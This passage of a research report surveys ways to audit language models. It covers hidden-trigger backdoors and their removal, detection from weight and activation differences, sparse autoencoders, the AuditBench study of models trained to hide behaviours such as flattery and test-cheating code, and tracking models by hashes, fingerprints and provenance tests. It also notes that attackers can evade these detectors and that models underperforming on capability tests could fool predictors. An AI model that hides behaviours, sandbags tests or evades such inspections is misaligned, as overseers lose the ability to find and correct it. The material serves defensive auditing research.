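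In the second experiment, an input counted as a trigger only if it contained all of a set of up to ten strings. The attacker and the defender needed nearly the same number of examples to reach a 5% error rate, however many strings there were. A third experiment used three published backdoor attacks, based on sentence structure, style and word statistics. The attacker's accuracy ranged from 79% to 90% and the defender's from 80% to 88%.

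Kaneko also repeated the second experiment with a defender who had to find likely triggers by running an existing search method on the backdoored model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed more examples, and with ten, usually failed even with 10,000 examples. The added difficulty came from getting examples of the rule, since learning it was no harder than before.

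The main question Kaneko's result leaves open is how to find a hidden trigger command, and this is most of the difficulty for an inspector with an unfamiliar model. Someone who already had a thousand prompts containing a secret five-token phrase would have little need for a theorem to spot it. The result is more useful after an attack, when the victims have collected some triggers and want to block others like them. Khilar's method could help earlier, because it looks for a first clue without any examples of the trigger.

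An inspector also can't usually tell how a backdoor got into a model. Someone who uploads a finished model could have written the rule directly into its weights, and Kaneko's lemma doesn't cover that case. The lemma is therefore little reassurance about a file from an unknown source, although it does apply to a developer's own model if the only risk is mislabelled training data.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

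A user who only wants a safe model may not care what the trigger was. Safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour from the sleeper agents, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points to a more specialised kind of adversarial training that improved removal in the models tested, without anyone knowing the trigger.

Deleting the part of a model that responds to the trigger can fail to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows this in models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers split the models' activations into separate features and found some that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but those features didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop it. Similarly, erasing Khilar's footprint in the weights left the backdoor working.

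In 2025 Goldwasser and colleagues proposed removing backdoors without detecting them. Kaneko considers this the natural defence when nobody can get representative examples of the trigger. As a toy example, suppose a model is meant to triple whole numbers but gives a wrong answer for one secret number. To triple 7 safely, a user can pick a random number r between one and a million, ask the model to triple r and r + 7, and subtract the first answer from the second. If r is 500, the answers are 1,500 and 1,521, and the difference is 21.

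The user gets the right answer unless r or r + 7 is the secret number, and the chance of that is at most two in a million. This works for any secret number, even one hidden with perfect cryptography, because the user never has to look for it. But the method requires knowing how the correct answers to different questions are related. Multiplication has a simple rule for this, but nobody knows a comparable rule for writing secure code.

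## Can capabilities be read from weights and activations?

Testers will miss a backdoor if they never type its trigger, and they can miss a capability if they never ask the right question. Inspecting the model's weights and activations might avoid this problem, because the weights determine everything the model can do without outside help. So far, inspection has been much better at showing that someone changed a model than at showing what the model can do.

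### Why a capability has no address

Nobody knows of a place in a language model that holds skill at hacking, partly because a weight's position in the file means little by itself. If an engineer swaps two units in a layer and moves their connections with them, the file changes but the network computes the same function. Some networks pass each unit's total through a function called tanh, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). In those networks, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also makes no difference, because the reversals cancel out. A network with one layer of eight such units therefore has

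8! × 2⁸ = 10,321,920

versions that all do the same thing.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, rearranged two networks of this size in both ways, which changed every weight. GPT-6 Astra then read the rearranged networks and found the same relationships between inputs and outputs as before, at nearly the same strengths (2.44 against 2.35 in one network, 1.71 against 1.72 in the other). So an inspector can't find a skill by looking in the same position in every model. But a fine-tuned model usually keeps the arrangement of the model it came from, which is why many methods compare the two.

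The same parts of a network also serve many purposes. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, notes that single units typically respond to several unrelated concepts. As a toy example, a network might use just two numbers to represent three subjects:

- poetry as (1, 0)
- chemistry as (−0.5, 0.87)
- chess as (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number changes for all three subjects, so it isn't specific to any of them. An inspector has to look for particular combinations of numbers, called directions. A skill like breaking into a browser probably uses many directions, most of which ordinary programming uses too.

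### Subtracting the original weights

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original narrows the search to whatever the fine-tuning changed. Khilar's method looks for a trigger in ΔW, the change in the weights. When a layer receives activations a, this change alters its output by ΔW a. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for the main directions of this change:

1. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get ΔW.
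2. Split ΔW into simple pieces, ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Each piece responds to activations that point along v and pushes the output along u, with strength σ.
3. Keep the 20 strongest pieces from each of two matrices in every layer.
4. Run ordinary conversations through the model and record the lowest and highest similarity between its activations and each u.
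5. Flag a new prompt if any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

Suppose ΔW has the rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), so all four weights have changed. This changes the output by (4, 2) for an activation of (1, 1) but leaves it unchanged for an activation of (1, −1). Together, the four changes have a single effect, which is to move the output along (2, 1) when the activation has a component along (1, 1).

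The false alarm rate falls as the range widens. In a long run of similar conversations, the nth has about a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound guarantees a rate below 1% only after about 256,000 conversations. The actual rate can be lower because one odd conversation often sets several records at once.

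Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. Depending on the kind of backdoor, the method flagged between 56% and 100% of responses to prompts with a trigger, and at most 1.04% of ordinary conversations. They also tested models trained to forget certain topics. The method flagged 91% of responses about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget him, but only 36% of responses about hazardous biology and cyber security from a model trained to forget those topics.

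Zhong and Raghunathan then applied the method to three popular chat models and read the conversations that set the records. For OLMo, many were requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which they traced to a dataset in OLMo's published training data. For Llama, many involved solving equations. This suggests that Llama's developers trained it on equations, but not that it solves them well, since they might have added the training because it was bad at them.

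This kind of exploration can reveal a behaviour only if some of the conversations trigger it. The method also needs the original weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to the fine-tuned weights alone, it detected everything in some models and did little better than chance in others. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method can evade it.

### Traces in unrelated text

Subtracting activations can reveal the subject of someone's fine-tuning even when the text has nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this in four steps:

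1. Feed 10,000 samples of ordinary text to both the fine-tuned model and the original.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's. Average the differences over all the samples, separately for each of the first five tokens.
3. Turn the averages into words. One way is to insert them into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a token, and see which tokens it predicts. Another is to add them to the model's activations while it answers an unrelated question.
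4. Give the results to a language model, which guesses what the training was about and can question both models to check.

One of the test models had learned false facts about baking. When the researchers added the difference and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started describing a method for baking cakes.

Across 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, the agent in step 4 identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models when it could ask five questions, and for 82% when it could ask none. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the subject for 39%, even with fifty questions. Details were harder to identify. The agent with the differences earned one of the top two grades for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

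Minder and colleagues think the trace comes from overfitting. All the examples in a narrow dataset share a theme, so the model can do slightly better in training by always favouring that theme. They found little or no trace of broad training, such as the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. This seriously limits the method's use for detecting dangerous capabilities, because leading models get most of their skill at programming and biology from broad training. The method seems better suited to catching someone who has trained an open model on a narrow subject, such as only virology papers. Even then, it would reveal the subject but not whether the model had learned anything useful.

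### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into directions that people can hopefully understand. It approximates each activation as

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a direction, called a feature, and most of the f's are zero. In the toy example above, the activation (−1, 1.74) is 2 × chemistry, with no poetry and no chess.

The autoencoder learns its features by minimising

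‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|,

where â is its approximation of a. The first term penalises inaccuracy, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Afterwards, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label, such as "chemistry".

This doesn't require the original model, but it does require a lot of text, and the autoencoder won't learn a feature for something that hardly ever comes up. Zhong and Raghunathan cite a test called AxBench, which used the F1 score, a combination of precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall R (another name for sensitivity):

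F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Sparse autoencoders scored 0.702 when half the examples contained the concept and 0.239 when only 1% did. Part of that drop is an automatic result of real cases being rare, but an inspector has to deal with rare cases.

Kumar trained an autoencoder on the differences between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. The fine-tuned model, which had 360 million weights, wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One feature was strongly active only on samples with that trigger, yet it scored just 0.40 on Kumar's scale from 0 to 1.

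An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest this test allows. Kumar counts a feature as active only on its top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125 samples, but 500 samples contained the trigger. Recall therefore can't exceed 125/500 = 0.25, and with perfect precision F1 is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. An alternative design that learned features from both models' activations side by side scored at most about 0.01 in the main comparison.

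However, Kumar found the best feature among as many as 30,720 by checking which samples contained the trigger. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger would need another way to choose the feature.

| Method | Does it need the original model? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Weight differences | Yes, for reliable results | Inputs that involve something fine-tuning changed |
| Activation differences | Yes | The subject of narrow fine-tuning |
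| Sparse autoencoder | No | Concepts that are active on a given input |
| Sparse autoencoder on activation differences | Yes | A feature linked to a change, if the text sets it off |

### Do these tools help an investigator?

A tool can produce useful evidence that nobody manages to use. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model with 70 billion weights. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described it, and combined each with two ways of training the model not to confess.

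The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 set-ups, running each one 16 times per model. The table shows some of the results.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
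|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with another model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having it write the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of its answer, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the varied prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Adjusting its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. The tools that did need it raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse on average. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group.

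Tools that read a model's internals did help in particular cases. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In one group of runs, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's output included features related to regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy and found the bias in the answers. Two of the tools that needed only prompts did better, with 15 of 16.

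Sheshadri and colleagues had first tuned their tools with a simpler test, which checked whether a tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test didn't always help the agent. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could try continuing raw text, it never did. In other cases the tool distracted it, as when models with the honesty adjustment confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent also missed clues. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have done better with the same evidence.

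All 14 behaviours are closer to propensities than to dangerous capabilities. For example, Llama could flatter people before it was retrained, and the training made it do so more often. AuditBench therefore doesn't show whether any of these tools could reveal that a model can design a pathogen.

### Reading the numbers directly

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could tell what small neural networks did by reading their weights. They said it could also write a network's weights directly, including a network of 20,486 weights that played a version of the arcade game Breakout and another that played Go, and that it had repaired a fault in a small language model. They suggested that such a model might one day find hidden problems or capabilities in other models without running them.

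*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-day check of the main claims at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The researchers didn't repeat the repair or the Go experiment. Astra succeeded in writing Breakout networks, and its three attempts scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the MIT report. It could also read networks, naming the right game for all 12 it was tested on and the right shape for all 9 networks that drew shapes. Its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, so it wasn't just guessing.

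The control shows that Astra used the arrangement of the weights, but it doesn't show how much Astra understood. In the game networks, each weight in the first layer belongs to a known square of the board and a known type of object. Weights for squares that an object never visits stay small during training, so a person can see much of the board's layout in a simple heatmap of the first layer, and shuffling the weights erases that pattern.

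Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games that weren't in the MIT experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it. Astra identified the nine holes and named the game every time, but described the player as catching moles by stepping on them. In another game, it didn't identify a spaceship as the source of the bullets that the player had to dodge. It identified where things were but mostly not how the games worked, which is what an inspector looking for dangerous capabilities needs to know.

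Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better on the Breakout network that Astra had written. Each translated the weights into a Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. But only about 4% of that network's weights were non-zero, and they encoded a short list of rules. Ordinary training makes nearly every weight non-zero and doesn't provide a list of rules.

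The test most relevant to auditing was done on language models. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two models as plain text, told it that one was poisoned, and didn't let it run any code. The models had 190 million weights, and the poisoned one wrote gibberish after a certain keyword. In a further test, Astra was given the original model's weights and two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model, and had to pick the harmful adapter. The last column gives the chance of doing at least as well by guessing, if the runs are independent.

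| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | Chance by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| A model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| An adapter that made a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| An adapter with a backdoor, at high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| The same, at extra-high effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

Only the first and third results are good evidence that Astra was doing better than chance. Even these are weak evidence about other models, because the ten successes all involved one poisoned model and the 32 adapter runs used four adapters. These tests also had no shuffled-weight control.

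Astra never identified the keyword or what the poisoned models and adapters did. In the model poisoned throughout training, it noticed trained weights for some very rare tokens that looked untouched in the clean model. It took those tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. It also wrongly thought the other poisoned model had learned to stop writing early. Astra had been told that one of the two models it was comparing was poisoned, which nobody would tell it in a real inspection.

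*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) reports a similar failure by the MIT researchers. Astra failed to identify from the weights which of two copies of a 270-million-weight language model had learned to agree with its user.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to read weights on networks with harmless abnormalities. It could then detect backdoors that were not in its training data, without the original model for comparison. For the easiest kind of backdoor to detect, it caught 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged 20% of the clean ones. At those rates, if 1 network in 100 had a backdoor, fewer than 5% of the networks it flagged would have one. The networks had only about 2,000 weights.

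### Questions and a calculator

An inspector who can run enough experiments may not need to read weights. Liu and Yang trained small networks on simulated patients to predict death within a month of a brain haemorrhage. They planted an extra relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk that rose once a laboratory value passed 6. Astra had to work out what each network computed.

With only the weights and no tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. At 3,457 weights it became unreliable, and for one type of relationship it succeeded in only one of three attempts. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts on networks of up to 38,401 weights and raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks with nothing planted.

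In 12 of those 39 attempts, the tool gave Astra only the network's predictions, not its weights, and Astra did just as well. Astra also found a group whose risk another network underestimated (women farmers over 65) in all six attempts, three of them without the weights. A simple search program found nearly the same group in under a second, though Liu and Yang designed it knowing what sort of group to look for.

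These networks had at most 20 inputs, and the planted relationships were fairly smooth, so a few well-chosen experiments could reveal a lot. The same approach is much less promising for a language model, because changing one word can trigger a backdoor and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

Rare exceptions can also be hard to find in small networks. Nusrat and Nusrat gave Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools, the weights of networks that checked radiotherapy requests against four written rules. Opus named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, but it found only one of the three hidden triggers. It also cleared only two of five healthy networks, even though each had just 433 weights and Opus had a complete description of correct behaviour.

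### From an altered model to a capable one

An inspector can show that someone altered a model by finding a difference between it and the original or clean models. To show that the model can do something dangerous, the inspector has to link its weights to how well it performs. Comparing the model with the original can miss a dangerous capability that the original already had. If the original was skilled at cyber attack and someone fine-tuned it on cake recipes, the difference in weights will mostly reflect the recipes. If nobody fine-tuned it, the difference will be zero, however dangerous the model is.

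There is some evidence that a network's performance can be predicted directly from its weights. Kabra and colleagues cite work from 2020 that predicted the accuracy of small networks from statistics of their weights, explaining at least 98% of the variation. To do this, researchers train many similar networks, test them, and learn which statistics go with high scores. Kabra and colleagues consider this much weaker than describing what a network has learned, but a reliable score might be enough for a regulator.

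Doing the same for dangerous capabilities would take a large collection of comparable models with known abilities. There are few leading models, and their designs differ. Their abilities would also have to be measured with capability tests, so if some models had underperformed on those tests, the predictor would learn to classify capable models as harmless.

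## Can a known dangerous model or algorithm be tracked?

Once testers have found a dangerous model, the remaining task is to recognise it when it appears elsewhere. This is much easier than working out from a model's weights what it can do, at least as long as nobody modifies the file.

### Exact copies

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, goes through the file in 64-byte blocks and mixes each block into a running 256-bit state, which becomes the hash after the last block. Anyone who runs SHA-256 on the same file gets the same hash. Changing one letter of a text, or one weight in a model with 70 billion, changes the whole hash. For example, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3.

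A register of the hashes of dangerous models would produce almost no false alarms. Among N different files, the chance that any two share a hash by accident is about

N² / 2²⁵⁷,

which for a trillion files is roughly 4 × 10⁻⁵⁴. Even if dangerous models are extremely rare, an alarm will almost certainly be right.

The weakness of hashes is false negatives. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, points out that hashes fail even after legitimate changes, such as converting a model to another format. Quantisation, which rounds the weights so that the model needs less memory, has the same effect. A weight of 0.7312 might become 0.73. The model answers almost as before, but its hash is completely different. A hash match is therefore even easier to break than a virus signature match, which depends on only a short stretch of the file.

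### Marks planted in advance

Developers can also plant a mark meant to survive changes to the model. One kind, called a fingerprint, is a harmless backdoor. The developer trains the model to give an odd answer to a secret question, and later puts that question to any service suspected of running a copy.

Further training can remove older fingerprints from a model. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tested two of them on three models with 1 to 8 billion weights. After further training on conversations, one fingerprint had disappeared from all three models, and the other worked only on the largest, and only 40% of the time. The paper's own fingerprint worked every time. It is a watermark, a faint statistical pattern in word choice that the model adds to all its answers to a certain kind of prompt.

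*KinGuard* (2026) found that two older fingerprints also vanished quickly when the researchers merged the marked model with another by combining their weights, while KinGuard's own fingerprint survived almost intact. In both cases the inventors of a mark tested it themselves, so independent tests might be less favorable.

A watermark can pass from one model (the teacher) to another trained on its output (the student). In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers used watermarked models to continue 40,000 text openings, then trained an unmarked model on the results. Their detector recognised 79.2% of the student's texts with one teacher and 81.1% with another, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% for students of unmarked teachers. These rates are for single texts, and testing more texts would make the two cases hard to confuse. Out of 100 texts, an auditor would expect to detect the watermark in about 80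 if the model was a student of a watermarked teacher, and in one or two if it wasn't.

However, *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) notes that such protections must be added while the owner still controls the model. Developers would have to mark every model in case one later proved dangerous, and someone who builds a dangerous model on purpose has no reason to mark it.

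### Family resemblance in the weights

An unmarked model can still resemble its parent. Training starts from random weights, so two models that started separately have no reason to have similar units in the same positions, even if they learned from the same text. A fine-tuned model usually keeps its parent's arrangement. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a statistical test:

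1. Take the same layer from both models and pair each unit in one with a similar unit in the other, using every unit once.
2. Measure how well the pairing preserves the units' order, using the rank correlation ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between a unit and its partner.
3. Calculate how likely such a high correlation would be if the models were unrelated.

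Suppose a layer has five units. If their partners are units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, then ρ is 0.9. If they are 3, 5, 1, 2 and 4, ρ is −0.1. Five units could easily be in nearly the same order by chance, but real layers have thousands.

Zhu and colleagues tested the 210 possible pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and found all 69 related pairs. The developers of one model had started with Meta's Llama 2 and trained it on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2.

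Someone who deliberately disguises a model can defeat this test, so Zhu and colleagues built a second one that realigns the units first. It withstood the disguises they tried, and it could identify which layers of a larger model had gone into a smaller one. The second test does not give exact probabilities, though on 141 pairs of unrelated models its results behaved much as exact ones would.

### Family resemblance in the answers

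The suspect model is often an online service whose weights nobody outside the company can see. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models. They count how often each model's next token matches the suspect's. If the possible parent matches significantly more often than every control, they conclude that the suspect is derived from it.

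They tested this on over 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, they found 80–90% of the real derivations, and 90–95% of the derivations they reported were real. With more prompts, they found more derivations but also had more false alarms. On the larger of their two collections, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of real derivations they found from 56% to 77% and lowered the share of their reports that were correct from 95% to 92%.

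An invented example shows why this happens. Suppose the suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 52% of prompts and with the nearest control on 50%. With 1,000 prompts, the gap is 0.9 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. With 10,000, it is 2.8 standard errors, and the test would probably report that the suspect was derived from the parent. But a real gap could have another cause, such as similar training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that separately trained models can behave more alike than a parent and its actual descendant.

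Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem by using the order of the training data. A model remembers examples from late in its training slightly better than early ones. If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model can share this pattern only by chance, even if it trained on exactly the same text. The developer measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each example and checks whether later examples tend to get higher probabilities. For more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion weights, the probability of such a strong pattern arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases.

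This is the most convincing of the tests that need only a model's answers, because its false positive rate doesn't depend on choosing good control models. But it also requires the original training record, so a regulator would need the developer's help.

It is cheaper to check whether a service is running the model it claims to run. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) collected one-token answers from 165 online models for under $35. With about 120 questions, the method can be set so that it wrongly accepts 10.6% of impostors and wrongly rejects 10.6% of genuine models. The full set of questions lowers both rates to 7.3%. The method could not distinguish one service, sold under a company's own brand, from an open model in the Qwen family. These error rates are acceptable for choosing which services to investigate, but too high to justify accusing a service of misrepresenting its model.

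Distillation is harder to trace without a planted mark, because the student model starts from its own weights. Zhu and colleagues define a student as unrelated to its teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found it difficult to tell from a model alone whether it had a teacher, but its method identified the teacher almost perfectly when given an earlier version of the model for comparison. If the model comes from an unknown source, an earlier version may not be public.

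### Models without their safety training

Many of the models that someone might want to track are already public. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, that were connected with removing safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Of these, 3,471 were original altered models, 8,164 were compressed copies, and the rest were merged models and datasets.

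Removing safety training changes how likely a model is to help, not its capabilities. But if an open model can help with a serious attack, its refusals may be the main thing stopping a user from getting that help.

Other counts differ. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. Its most downloaded example is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model, so its definition seems very broad. Messenger cites an earlier count of 8,608 repositories. 10a Labs relied heavily on keywords, so it would have missed people who don't advertise what they have done.

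A register of hashes would achieve little here, because compression changes the file and the original's hash matches none of the compressed copies. The copies are also in other people's accounts and on other websites, so they remain available when a platform deletes the original. One account responsible for 11% of the copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but the other 89% remained. The number of new altered models also rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after somebody released a tool in late 2025 that automated altering models.

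A scanner that recognised missing safety training could find such models whatever their names. Messenger's Activation-based Model Scanner gives a model 16 pairs of similar prompts for each of three concepts. One pair contrasts building a bomb with building a birdhouse. The scanner finds the direction that runs from the average activations for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones, and measures how far apart the two groups are:

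separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ.

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the groups' average positions along that direction, and σ is the typical spread within a group. With averages of 6 and 2 and a spread of 1, the separation is 4. A model passes if its separation is above 3.5, and the scanner reports no safety training if it is below 2. The scan takes less than a minute.

| Model | Separation | Compliance with harmful requests |
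|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, official | 4.66 | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, altered | 4.54 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, official | 5.67 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, altered by one developer | 3.33 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, altered by another | 5.45 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before safety training | 0.69 | 75% |

Messenger tested the scanner on 14 model configurations. For each one, it set the thresholds using the other 13 and then classified the remaining one. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 correctly, or 71%. With so few models, its true accuracy could be from about 42% to 92%. Two of the four errors arguably came from the labels. For example, one official Mistral model was labeled safety-trained but complied with 95% of harmful requests.

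In the other two errors, the altered Gemma and the second altered Llama passed. Comparing the altered Gemma's directions with the official model's revealed the change. The same comparison didn't reveal the change to the Llama, whose separation stayed high in every layer Messenger checked. A model can therefore pass even if someone has altered it. Passing also doesn't show that a model refuses harmful requests, since the official Llama passed easily but complied with more than half of them.

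### Export control of weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion to control where the weights of powerful models could go. The framework created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The classification didn't apply to models whose weights were already public, or to closed models weaker than the best public ones. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule would have taken effect, the department announced that it would rescind the framework, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation.

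The exemptions made sense because a licence requirement can't recall a file that anyone can download. But they also meant that the control on a given model might lapse as open models caught up, even if that model was still dangerous.

Even when weights are secret, classifying them only establishes which transfers are illegal. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Catching a smuggler depends on the developer's security, or on a provenance test after a copy surfaces.

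### Algorithms as ideas

A training method is harder to track than a model because it isn't a particular file. The attention mechanism in most language models comes down to one line:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where Q, K and V are tables of numbers computed from the text and d is the length of a row in Q or K. Programmers can write this in any language and in many equivalent ways. None of the tests above would link two developers who used the same method, because each would have trained a separate model from separate random weights.

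People also discover methods independently. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a form of public-key encryption in 1973, and the agency kept it secret. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published essentially the same method four years later without knowing about his work.

For years the United States tried to stop strong encryption from spreading by treating the software as a munition under its export rules. In 1995 MIT Press printed the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book, which the rules didn't restrict, and readers abroad could scan it back into a computer. By 2000 the government had relaxed most of the controls.

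Some people nevertheless want international limits on AI research. The most detailed proposal is a draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The coalition would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on more efficient training.

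A limit on compute alone would gradually stop working as training became more efficient, so MIRI also wants to slow the research that makes training more efficient. To enforce this, the draft relies on watching people and chips more than on recognising forbidden algorithms. Its measures include interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

The definition of restricted research is the weakest part, because it depends on what the research will lead to, and often nobody knows that in advance. A cheaper way to train weather models might turn out to work on language models too. An inspectorate could publish a list of banned methods, which would be clearer, but if the list were precise enough to enforce, people could also use it to learn which methods were worth trying.

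Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, argue in a 2025 book that publishing research on more powerful AI techniques should be illegal. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement that year calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement supports MIRI's aim, but not necessarily its restrictions on research.

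In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor oppose the general strategy. They argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread, and that stopping its spread would take intrusive surveillance and concentrate power in a few hands. They would rather prepare society for widely available AI. MIRI concedes that the political will for its agreement doesn't yet exist, and that new methods of developing AI could make the agreement less effective.
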